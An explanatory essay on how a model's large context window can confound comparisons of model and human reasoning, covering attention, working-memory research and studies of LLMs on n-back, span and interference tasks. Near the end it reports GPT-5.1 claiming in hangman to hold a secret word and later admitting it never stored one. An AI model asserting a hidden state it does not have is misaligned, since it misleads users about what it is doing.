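# Context window size as a confounder in AI capability evaluations

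## Context windows, human working memory and confounded tests

A language model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can use at one time. A *token* is the unit of text it reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The leading models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, whereas a person can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind. If a test demands a lot of memory, that difference can raise the model's score above the person's even when the model reasons no better. Context window size is then a confounder, because it affects the comparison but is not what the test is meant to measure.

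The same problem arises when comparing people. To multiply 347 by 286, someone can work out 347 × 200 = 69,400, then 347 × 80 = 27,760, then 347 × 6 = 2,082, and add the results to get 99,242. Most adults who remember the method can do this with a pencil, but doing it in their heads is much harder. While working out the last product, they have to remember the running total (97,160) as well as the 347 and the 6, which makes nine digits before any carrying. The arithmetic is the same either way, including the nine single-digit products. The pencil changes only the *memory load*, which is how much information a task requires someone to keep available in order to answer. If an examiner gave paper to only half a class and that half scored higher, the difference would mostly reflect the paper rather than skill at multiplication.

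### How a model looks things up in its context

According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in its Gemini models is about four characters long, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. A short word such as "cat" can be one token, and a long word takes several. A model writes one token at a time, adding each to the text so far and running again on the longer text to produce the next.

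What lets it use the earlier text is an operation called *attention*, the core of the transformer, the network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and that nearly all large language models now use. At each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The key works as a label by which later tokens can find this one. The value is the content they get if they do. The query encodes what sort of information would be useful at the current position. To process the token at position *t*, the network compares its query with the key of every token up to that point and turns the matches into weights that add up to one:

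weight(*t*, *i*) = exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *q*ₜ is the current query, *k*ᵢ is the key of token *i*, *d* is the length of the key, and the sum runs over all tokens *j* up to *t*. The network then takes a weighted average of the values. If one key matches the query far better than the others, the result is close to a lookup of that token's value. The network does this many times, in dozens of layers.

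Later text cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software computes them once and stores them. The store grows with every token until the window is full. Distance does not appear in the formula, and a name on the first page is still there, unaltered, 900,000 tokens later. (Distance does matter somewhat in practice, because designers add information about position, and in some models certain layers cover only the nearby text.)

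The size of a model's context window limits how much text the model can use, but is a poor estimate of how much it does use. A model can have access to every token and still miss the relevant one. Its attention weights have to add up to one, so in a longer text more tokens share the weight in each lookup. Mai and Attia warned in *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford comparison of ten models, that "support for long inputs does not equate to strong long context capabilities". They pointed out that earlier models had failed even to find a single sentence planted in a long document. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, likewise tells developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot.

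### Writing as memory

A model produces each token by running the text once through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many successive operations it can perform before choosing that token. A model that must give the product of 347 and 286 immediately is in roughly the position of a person multiplying without a pencil. If it first writes "347 × 200 = 69,400", those digits become tokens with stored keys and values, which the network can look up when it adds the partial products. Intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can refer back to are called a *chain of thought*.

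Writing on paper is a good but inexact parallel to a chain of thought. Paper gives a person only storage, while a chain of thought also gives the model more computation, since each additional token is another pass through the layers. If the score drops when an experimenter turns off the chain of thought, the experimenter cannot conclude from the drop alone that the model was short of memory.

Anthropic counts a model's thinking toward its context window, but whether that thinking stays there from one exchange to the next depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have windows of 200,000 tokens. By default, Anthropic's interface deletes Opus 4.1's earlier thinking when a new user message arrives, but keeps Opus 4.5's. In a test that runs over many exchanges, only Opus 4.5 can then use its earlier thinking, even though the published window sizes are identical.

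### Window sizes in late 2026

The main developers offer context windows of about one million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives one million for every current Claude model, from Fable 5.2 down to the small and cheap Haiku 5.5, with at most 128,000 tokens of output. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, for Google's frontier model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and one million for Meta's Muse Wonder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, the sum of the model's maximum input (922,000) and maximum output (128,000). OpenAI has since announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

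A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words by Google's rule of thumb. Anthropic once counted 72,000 tokens in *The Great Gatsby*, so a million-token context window would hold almost fourteen copies.

The spread was far wider in 2025, when the ten models that Mai and Attia compared had windows from 300,000 to 10 million tokens. Now that the leading models have converged, window size can explain little of the difference between their scores, provided that each model gets its full window in the test, which does not always happen. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in the chat product, half of what the same model has through the API. Window size can still confound comparisons with older models and, most of all, comparisons with people.

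### What people can hold in mind

*Working memory* is the human capacity to hold a small amount of information in mind while using or changing it. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* that it has two components, storage and the manipulation of what is stored. The digit span test shows the difference. A tester reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it. People can typically repeat seven digits in the original order but only five in reverse, which requires them to manipulate the digits as well as store them.

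The number seven goes back to the psychologist George Miller, whose article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) put the span of immediate memory at about that many items. His more lasting point was that the limit applies to *chunks*, familiar groups that people treat as single units, however much information each contains. Miller described a colleague, Sidney Smith, who learned to rename short runs of binary digits as single numbers (101 becomes 5, for instance) and could then repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake. Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), argued that seven is too high, because people asked to remember digits silently rehearse and group them. Cowan found a limit of about four chunks in experiments that prevent both. The two figures conflict less than they appear to, since Miller's includes the benefit of rehearsal and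 grouping, which Cowan's excludes.

Chunks come from experience, and experts have more of them. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The memory load of a test item therefore depends on the person as well as the item. A chess problem that overloads a novice's memory may take up two or three chunks of a master's. For the same reason, a *human baseline* (the score of people on the same test, together with the conditions under which they took it) depends a good deal on who those people were.

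Chunks are stored in long-term memory, which holds facts and skills and has no comparable limit on the number of items. Long-term memory is separable from working memory. Some patients with localized brain damage lose only the first and others lose only the second, as de Langis and colleagues note. In the multiplication example, 6 × 7 = 42 comes from long-term memory, and the running total is in working memory. Language models have a rough equivalent of long-term memory, which Anthropic calls parametric memory. It is the knowledge that training has built into the model's weights, the numerical settings of the network. A model that was trained on a test's questions may have an unfair advantage because of this memory, but that is a separate problem, and changing the size of the context window does not fix it.

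Developers often describe the context window as the model's working memory. Anthropic does too, but rightly puts the term in quotation marks, because what a person holds in mind is easily lost. De Langis and colleagues note that in a span test, the items disappear as soon as the tester has presented them, and the person's memory of them then decays quickly and suffers interference from whatever comes next. Text in a context window remains available word for word, without effort. The window is therefore more like a desk covered in notes than like human working memory, and a person using those notes is a fairer match for the model than a person reciting digits. The comparison with notes breaks down when the model has to manipulate information, because experiments have found limits there that the size of the window would not predict.

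### What makes a test confounded

A *confound* is a factor that affects scores, differs between the groups compared, and is not what the test claims to measure. The enormous gap between a model's million tokens and a person's four chunks becomes a confound when an item's memory load exceeds what people can keep available under the test conditions but is well within the model's capacity. The gap makes no difference on a question that requires keeping two facts in mind, because both can do it, and it does little harm if people have the text in front of them, a pencil and enough time.

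The last condition, about what the test claims to measure, is a matter of *construct validity*. Psychologists use "construct" for a quality, such as anxiety or reasoning ability, that can't be observed directly and must be inferred from behaviour. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it claims to measure, an idea that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Samuel Messick later distinguished two ways a test can fall short. It may measure something irrelevant, as when a mathematics paper in difficult English partly tests reading, or it may leave out part of the construct. Memory load can cause either failure, depending on the claim. If the claim is that a model can review a 2,000-page contract file, keeping 2,000 pages available is part of the job, and a test that didn't require it would be too narrow.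 If the claim is that the model reasons better than lawyers do, the same requirement is irrelevant and makes the test partly a measure of memory.

Reasoning here means drawing conclusions from information available to the test-taker, and keeping that information available counts as a separate ability. Some psychologists would resist this choice, since working memory and general problem-solving are closely related in people. *Reasoning depth* is the number of dependent inferences an item requires, regardless of the length of its text. For example, a three-line logic puzzle may require a dozen inferences, each depending on the one before, whereas finding one subscriber's number in a directory of 100,000 names requires very few.

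Depth and memory load are easy to define separately but harder to separate in a test, because inferences produce intermediate results that the test-taker has to store. The question "What is 347 × 286?" contains only six digits, but for a person without paper, nearly all of its difficulty comes from keeping track of intermediate results that aren't in the question. An evaluator therefore cannot judge an item's memory load by its length, and a short test can still be confounded by memory limits.

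In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the actual use of that language under constraints such as limited memory. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is a grammatical English sentence, but most people get lost when they hear it. Given the sentence in writing and a minute to think, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Their failure on first hearing is therefore weak evidence that they don't know the grammar. Similarly, a low score on a reasoning test can understate the ability of a person without paper or a model whose context was too small for the working.

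## How memory load can reverse a comparison of reasoning

A low score can come from weak reasoning, from too little memory, or from some of each. To see how much this matters in a comparison, suppose that a correct answer takes two things: enough memory to keep the relevant information available, and enough reasoning ability to draw the conclusion from it. The chance of success is then the product of two probabilities:

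P = s(*R* − *r*) × s(*M* − *m*)

*R* and *M* are the test-taker's reasoning and memory, *r* is the reasoning the item demands, and *m* is its memory load. The logistic function, s(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the difference between an ability and a demand into a probability. It gives 50% when the two are equal, 73% when the ability is one unit higher, 95% when it is three units higher, and 5% when it is three units lower. The units are arbitrary, and there is no fixed conversion between units of memory and units of reasoning.

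In this invented example, a person has *R* = 2 and *M* = 0, and a language model has *R* = 1 and *M* = 5, so the model reasons less well but has far more memory. Both take items with *r* = 1. If memory were no obstacle, the person would succeed 73% of the time and the model 50%.

Under a heavy load (*m* = 3), the person's memory is sufficient 5% of the time and the model's 88% of the time. Multiplying by the reasoning probabilities gives the person a score of about 3% and the model 44%. Under a light load (*m* = −3), the person's memory is sufficient 95% of the time and the model's almost always. The person then scores about 70% and the model about 50%.

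| Memory load *m* | Person | Model | Model's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| −1 | 53% | 50% | −4 |
| 1 | 20% | 49% | 29 |
| 3 | 3% | 44% | 41 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 25% | 25 |
| 7 | 0.1% | 6% | 6 |

Both test-takers' abilities and the reasoning demand are the same in every row. Yet an evaluator who used only items with *m* = 3 would probably report that the model reasons far better than the person, which is false by construction.

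### Can one ability make up for the other?

Multiplying assumes that spare memory cannot make up for weak reasoning, or vice versa. If the two could substitute for each other freely, a more natural formula would average *R* − *r* and *M* − *m* and apply the logistic function once. With the same invented numbers, the model would then score 73% to the person's 27% under the heavy load, and 98% to 88% under the light one. No load could put the person ahead, because the model has more ability in total. So the reversal happens only if memory and reasoning are what psychometricians call *noncompensatory*.

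There is a good argument that strong reasoning cannot fully make up for poor memory, at least when a task has stages. *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models* explains that high ability at a later stage cannot make up for an error at an earlier one, which can be modelled by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage. Someone who has forgotten a premise, for example, gains little from being good at logic. Direct evidence is more limited. In *Use of a Variable Compensation Item Response Model*, Simpson (2005) analysed data on 14,875 British children who had completed matrix puzzles, in which the solver supplies the missing piece of a pattern. Simpson expected that one ability would make up less for another as a puzzle's working-memory load increased, but found only "some evidence" of this.

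Failing a test of object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, may reflect poor memory. Jean Piaget thought infants under about nine months lacked object permanence because they do not search for a toy under a cloth. Later researchers suggested that the infants might understand that the toy still exists but forget about it, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025). To account for memory when testing AI agents, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) multiplies an agent's memory performance by a logistic function of its object permanence minus the item's demand. This demand grows with the number of hiding places and the time the object stays hidden.

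To check the method, one team invented 30 artificial agents with known abilities, and a second team tried to infer those abilities from the scores alone. The second team described the agents correctly in about 75% of cases and did especially well with agents that had a single weakness. It failed to identify the agents that faked object permanence, for example by going to where the reward was last visible. Scores can therefore reveal which ability is lacking if the items vary enough and the formula includes the strategies the test-takers actually use.

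*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Its formula has an adjustable setting that ranges from plain averaging to letting the weakest ability alone decide the result. Most reasoning tests probably fall somewhere in between. Sidney Smith, for example, used a skill, renaming binary digits, to get round a memory limit.

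### What a changing gap can show

The product formula suggests a test. Dividing the model's chance of success by the person's gives

P(model) / P(person) = [s(*R*ₘₒ − *r*) / s(*R*ₚₑ − *r*)] × [s(*M*ₘₒ − *m*) / s(*M*ₚₑ − *m*)]

where "mo" marks the model's abilities and "pe" the person's. The memory load *m* appears only in the second bracket. If the two have equal memory, that bracket equals one whatever the load, and the ratio of their scores stays put. In the invented example it climbs from 0.7 under the light load to nearly 13 under the heavy one. An evaluator can therefore hold the reasoning demand fixed, change only the memory load, and see whether the relative scores move.

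Most published comparisons give the gap in percentage points instead, which can mislead. Take two people with the same memory (*M* = 0) but different reasoning (*R* = 2 and *R* = 1). They score 70% and 48% under the light load, and 3% and 2% under the heavy load. The gap shrinks from 22 points to 1 even though their memory is equal. This is a *floor effect*, in which scores can't differ much because nearly everyone fails. The last rows of the table show another, as the model's lead falls from 41 points to 6 while the memory load keeps rising. A *ceiling effect* occurs when nearly everyone succeeds. If the items are very easy in both reasoning and memory (*r* = −4, *m* = −6), the person scores 99.5% and the model 99.3%, so the scores barely reflect the person's better reasoning.

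Switching to ratios helps only if the product formula is right. Under the averaging formula, the model's advantage over the person is the same at every load before the logistic function converts it to a probability, yet the ratio of their scores still falls from 2.7 to 1.1 as the load lightens. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for psychology experiments in general, arguing that researchers can learn little from a change in the gap between probabilities until they specify how those probabilities relate to the underlying ability. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* extends the warning to any scale with a floor and a ceiling.

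A change in who leads is better evidence than a change in the size of the lead. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) reviews Loftus's argument that a suitable change of scale can remove an interaction (a gap that depends on another variable) if the lines on the graph do not cross. If they cross, no rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can remove the interaction. So if a person leads 70 to 50 and then trails 3 to 44 when only the memory load changes, the choice of scale cannot explain the reversal.

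The lack of a reversal proves much less. Suppose the invented model had *R* = 3, so that it also reasoned better than the person. It would lead by 88% to 70% under the light load and by 78% to 3% under the heavy one, but most of the second lead would be due to memory. The size of the gap under a light load is therefore more informative than which of them scores higher.

Sorting an existing benchmark's items into short and long isn't enough to provide this evidence, because long items are likely to be harder in other ways too. Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate 19,535 benchmark items for their cognitive demands, and found that demanding items tend to need many abilities at once. The demands were so closely correlated that the researchers merged 16 capabilities into eight. The more informative experiments therefore vary length and reasoning difficulty separately.

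### Where memory load comes from

The single symbol *m* covers three difficulties, and they have different cures.

A test item may contain more than a person can hold in mind. If an examiner reads out ten unfamiliar definitions and then asks a question that depends on six of them, many people will fail because they have forgotten some of the definitions. Letting people consult a written copy almost completely solves this problem.

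Having access to a text does not help someone who has no time to read it. At 240 words a minute, a fairly typical speed for an adult, a 100,000-word contract file takes about seven hours to read. A lawyer with two hours may miss the decisive clause without having forgotten anything. This is a limit of time, but it affects the score in the same way as forgetting, since the lawyer does not have the information when it is needed. More time or a way to search the file would solve the problem.

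The remaining difficulty is keeping track of intermediate results, as when multiplying 347 by 286. Rereading the question does not bring them back, so the person needs something to write on. Simpson points out that someone solving a matrix puzzle has to work out the patterns governing the shapes and shading and also keep track of plans and progress mentally.

The formula contains only the difference *M* − *m*, so giving a person more memory has the same effect in it as reducing the item's load. An evaluator still needs to know which difficulty is limiting the person. Giving a pencil to someone who is short of reading time will change little, and a careless evaluator might conclude that memory load was never the problem.

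### Competence, performance and fair comparisons

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people with machines. In a multiply embedded sentence like the one about the rat, the cat and the dog, a listener has to remember three nouns until the verbs arrive. Another nested clause would add a noun to remember, raising *m* in the formula, but would require no new grammatical knowledge. Firestone contrasts the difficulty of such sentences with an English speaker's failure to understand Mandarin, which is due to a lack of knowledge.

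Psychologists face the same question with infants and animals. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Removing the suspected obstacle doesn't always reveal an ability, however. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, to sign instead, but he never acquired the grammar.

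Firestone offers three guidelines for what he calls species-fair comparisons, each with a case from image recognition:

- **Limit machines like humans.** Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network call a cat a dog. Elsayed and colleagues gave such networks a simulated retina, and the changes that still fooled them also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly. The counterpart for memory is to restrict how much text the language model can use.
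- **Limit humans like machines.** Networks had confidently labelled an image of meaningless noise as a crossword puzzle, but they could choose only from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. In the same spirit, if a language model must answer at once without a chain of thought, a person could answer at once without paper.
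- **Align the task with each species.** People recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch reaches a critical size, and then fail abruptly. Networks had seemed to decline gradually, but on patches chosen for people. With patches chosen for the networks, Funke and colleagues found the same abrupt drop. A fair reasoning test might likewise give the person a printed text and a pencil, and the model the same text in its context window.

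The first two guidelines involve restricting one side. For memory, it usually makes more sense to help the person, as experiments do when they equalise access to the material. Only the guideline on alignment clearly allows this.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the argument to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They warn against overlooking *auxiliary task demands*, which lower a score but are incidental to the ability being tested. One of their examples is arithmetic without pen and paper. Another is a 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues, which found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across embedded clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than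 any the people had seen.

The same demand can also be harder for models than for people. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet in letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABD as PQR is to what?", language models did worse, but people did almost as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' grasp of analogy was fragile. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep count, but can look back at the printed alphabet.

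Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term *anthropofabulation* for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, one that leaves out the help people depend on. Researchers have, for instance, tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with a stranger behind plexiglass. Critics also complain that networks need thousands of examples where an infant needs one. Buckner answers that ten minutes with a new toy gives the infant tens of thousands of views, if one counts the different angles and the replay during sleep. A mathematician's notebook is another form of help that is easily forgotten.

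### When the machine does better

All three works are mainly about machines that do worse than people. Firestone states this focus at the start. Buckner answers four criticisms, each alleging that neural networks fall short of humans. Millière and Rathkopf's point about auxiliary demands is also about failures, and they think researchers already question language models' successes readily enough.

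People usually question a model's success because it may have reached the right answer in the wrong way, for example by having seen the question in training. Mitchell's group asked several models to solve visual puzzles and state the rule behind each one. When a model's answer was correct, its stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Judging the models by accuracy alone therefore overstated their abstract reasoning.

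A memory advantage, by contrast, cannot raise the invented model's score above the 50% that its reasoning earns, because neither factor in the formula can exceed one. Its 44% under the heavy load slightly understates its reasoning. The person's 3% is the misleading score because it understates their reasoning far more.

The competence argument still applies, but now the test may hide the person's ability, much as the infants' clumsiness hid what they knew about gravity. Firestone discusses a similar case in a short passage on computer games. Programs that beat the best human players could see the whole map at all times, calculate at machine speed and react faster than any human. Firestone uses these advantages to explain why the programs' play looked strange, but they also affect what the victories show about strategy.

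The claim that memory held the person back is still a hypothesis. Buckner's warning about flattering beliefs about people also applies to the assumption that anyone would have solved the problem with a pencil. The evaluator has to provide a pencil, or enough time, and test again. If the invented person's score rises from 3% towards 73%, memory was the obstacle. If a real person's score barely changes once the memory load is removed, the likelier explanation is the one that held for Nim.

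A model's reasoning is no less real because its memory is unlike a human's. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for dismissing a solution because people would have reached it differently, and they argue that a method should be judged by whether it works in general. A model that solves a fifty-step problem by rereading its own working has still solved it. But if the person it is compared with had no paper, that matters when someone claims that the model reasons better than people do.

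## What language models can hold and manipulate

A single number for memory, such as *M* = 5, suits a hypothetical model better than a real one. Some real models can repeat a list of fifty digits perfectly but cannot reverse a list of fifteen, even though the whole list is in the context window both times. How far a model's memory exceeds a person's therefore depends on what the model has to do with the material.

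### The n-back task

In the *n-back task*, a common test of working memory, letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. If the letters are K, P, F, P, the last one is a match in the 2-back version but not in the 1-back or 3-back version. The participant has to remember the last *n* letters in order and update that list with every new letter. Most people's performance drops sharply at *n* = 3.

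Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the *n*-back task to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. For each *n* from 1 to 3, the model saw 50 sequences of 24 letters, in which a third of the letters were matches. The researchers scored it with *d′*, which measures how well the answers separate matches from non-matches. A *d′* of 0 means guessing. They set their threshold at a *d′* of 1, which a model would reach by, for example, answering "match" to 69% of the matches and 31% of the non-matches. GPT-3.5 fell to about 1 at *n* = 3, so they put its capacity at about three items, much like a person's. Neither feedback after each answer nor an instruction to think step by step raised the limit.

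That result was strange for a model that had the whole sequence in its context window. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2025) asked whether the model had understood the task. They gave the same sequences to GPT-3.5 and seven models whose weights anyone can download, and had each model name the earlier letter it was using for the comparison. All eight were perfect at 1-back. At 2-back, the four weakest named the right letter at most 15% of the time. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, nearly always named the letter one step back, so it was doing the 1-back task. Even in ten short practice sequences with feedback, it never got two answers right in a row. If a person made these mistakes, a psychologist would explain the instructions again rather than record a memory limit.

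GPT-3.5 scored in the middle, at 51%. Hu and Lewis looked more closely at another mid-ranking model, Gemma 2 27B, and found that it began by doing the correct task but drifted into 1-back as its mistakes accumulated. It also gave more 1-back answers as they planted more of them among its earlier replies.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 57% at 10-back. Its 10-back accuracy rose to 72% when it was first given worked examples of every easier version. GPT-3.5's apparent limit of three was therefore probably due at least partly to losing track of the instructions. But accuracy also fell gradually in a model that had clearly understood the instructions, so misunderstanding them does not fully explain the limit.

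### Digits forwards and backwards

De Langis and colleagues gave a fuller set of working-memory tests to six open models from 2024, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. The models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Besides n-back and digit span, the set included two *complex spans*, which interrupt the memorising with another task. In operation span, the test-taker alternates between checking a sum and memorising a number, then recalls all the numbers. Reading span works the same way, but the test-taker memorises words and judges whether sentences make sense.

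The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over different prompt wordings. The human values are approximate because the researchers estimated them from other published studies.

| | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back | Operation span | Reading span | 15 digits backward | 50 digits forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | 75 | 72 | 93 | 97 | 21 | 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91 | 72 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 59 | 100 |
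| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 67 | 99 | 92 | 18 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 82 | 82 | 99 | 94 | 83 | 100 |
| Qwen2 7B | 99 | 89 | 85 | 96 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2 72B | 78 | 74 | 70 | 93 | 97 | 51 | 100 |
| People (approx.) | 98 | 91 | 75 | 53 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

All six models repeated fifty digits almost without error, whereas people typically manage seven. Their accuracy at reversing fifteen digits ranged from 0% to 83%, with the larger model of each pair doing much better. Qwen2 7B repeated fifty digits every time but never reversed fifteen correctly. The digits were all in the prompt, so its difficulty was in manipulating them. The instructions allowed only the reversed digits in the answer, so it could not write out intermediate steps.

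People would also fail at fifteen digits backward, so the models are still ahead there, as they are on both complex spans. But all six models scored below the human estimate on 2-back, and only two scored above it on 3-back. The models' very large advantage on tests that require only storage can disappear when a test requires constant updating.

### Card sorting and distracting letters

Psychologists group working memory with cognitive flexibility and attentional control under the name *executive functions*. De Langis and colleagues measured flexibility with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the test-taker matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of symbols. The test-taker is told only whether each match is right or wrong, and has to work out the rule from that. The researchers changed the rule every 10 to 15 cards, without warning.

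Healthy adults sort about 77% of the cards correctly. With instructions like those that people receive, the six models sorted between 12% and 32% correctly, compared with about 33% for picking one of the three rules at random for each card. Spelling out a strategy raised the best score only to 52%. More than half of people's mistakes come from sticking to the old rule after a change, but the models made few mistakes of that kind because they rarely settled on a rule. All the earlier cards and verdicts were still in the models' context windows, so they had the information they needed but failed to use it.

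The researchers tested attentional control with the flanker task, in which the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the rest. The test-taker gives one response for X or C and another for B or V. In XXCXX, all the letters have the same response, but in BBCBB, the outer letters have a different response from the middle one. People get about 95% of conflicting strings like BBCBB right, and the models got 40% to 60%.

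De Langis and colleagues attribute these errors to distraction, but the models may instead have failed to find the middle letter. The strings had 5 to 11 letters, and a model may have to count to find the middle, which a person sees at a glance. Picking the wrong letter would produce the same pattern of scores, because a model would lose marks only on the conflicting strings. On the others, any letter gives the right answer.

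Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, did far better on this task. On conflicting strings, a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 91%, against 47% for the ordinary version, and reasoning raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 64% to over 98%. The reasoning models often wrote thousands of tokens to make a decision that takes a person less than half a second. Reasoning gave no consistent benefit on backward digits or reading span, where many errors came from chains of thought that never reached a conclusion. In card sorting, the reasoning Llama did no better than the ordinary one, and Qwen3 8B reached 53% at best.

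All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how the leading models would perform. The finding that a model can store a great deal of information and still be bad at using it is more likely to hold for newer models.

### Holding something that is not written down

A language model doing the n-back task can still see the earlier letters in its context window, whereas a person has to remember them. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests therefore measure use of the context window, not working memory. In their view, a proper test must require the model to keep something that appears nowhere in the text. They devised three such tasks and tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025.

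The simplest test is number guessing. The user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and a reply prewritten by the researchers confirms that it has. Starting from this same exchange each time, the researchers asked 200 times whether the number was 1, and did the same for every other number up to 10. If the model has settled on a number and answers truthfully, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to one. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they answered "no" to nearly everything.

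A few sums came close to one, including 1.09 for one version of GPT-4o, but that was probably a coincidence. When the researchers changed the range, the same model's sum was 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3 and 0.08 for the numbers 1 to 20. Even a sum of exactly one wouldn't prove much, because a model could get it without having stored anything by answering "yes" only to seven, a favourite of both models and people.

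In the second task, the model has to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games and the smaller GPT-4o mini in all 200. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models held no object in memory and tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers. But in a control experiment that named the object in every question, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 games, and in 145 when the prompt also gave the correct ranking of the objects by size, weight and so on. The lack of a remembered object can therefore explain only a small part of the failures.

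The third task is a mathematical trick. The model picks four numbers in secret, repeats them to make eight, and then moves and discards numbers according to instructions that guarantee the last two will be identical. No model gave two identical numbers more than 26% of the time without writing out steps, and most did so less than 10% of the time. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 attempts and o3-mini in 97%, but two other reasoning models, o1-mini and o4-mini, succeeded in only 50% and 36%.

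Newer models have had the same trouble keeping secrets. In hangman, one player chooses a word and the other guesses its letters. In an example from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 said it had thought of a five-letter word and that the word did not contain the letter A. When the user asked whether the word existed, the model answered that it had never stored one and that its claim to be thinking of a word "was role-play". A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the other results. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), a small study of five games in which ChatGPT had to keep a secret number, leaves open whether training could give models a private place to store information.

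Language models have either more working memory than people or almost none, depending on whether the definition includes the text in the context window. De Langis and colleagues include it, and Huang and colleagues exclude it. The first definition is more useful for judging whether a test is confounded, because the test-taker needs to have the information at the right time, however it is stored. The second becomes important when an evaluator forbids the model to write anything before its answer, because the model then has to keep track of intermediate results without writing them down.

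### When old values get in the way

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to a set of variables and then asked for the latest value of each. The stream was like a hospital log in which new readings of a patient's blood pressure and heart rate keep replacing the old ones. There were 46 variables with 3 to 400 values each, so the longest stream had 18,400 entries.

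Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and it reached zero for many models. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same variable, though under the heaviest loads the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Psychologists call this disruption of newer memories by older ones *proactive interference*.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the stream the same length and changed only the number of variables in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two variables but got less than 5% right when it had to report all 46. Neither the length of the stream nor the number of old values changed, so the experiment mainly shows a limit on how many variables a model can track at once. Similarly, in a comparison of 30 open models, larger models resisted interference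 better, while the size of the context window had no detectable effect.

Telling the models to forget the earlier values barely helped, and their mistakes then clustered around that instruction. Chain of thought did not help in three of the four model pairs Wang and Sun compared. The one effective remedy was inserting a fake exchange, in which the user asks for the current values and the assistant supplies them, so that the remaining updates looked like a new task.

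Wang and Sun contrast the models' steady decline with human recall, which levels off as old values accumulate. The claim about people comes from earlier psychology experiments, not from people taking this test. Nobody could listen to 18,400 updates and recall the last value of all 46 variables, but a person with a printed log could read backwards from the end until every variable had turned up.

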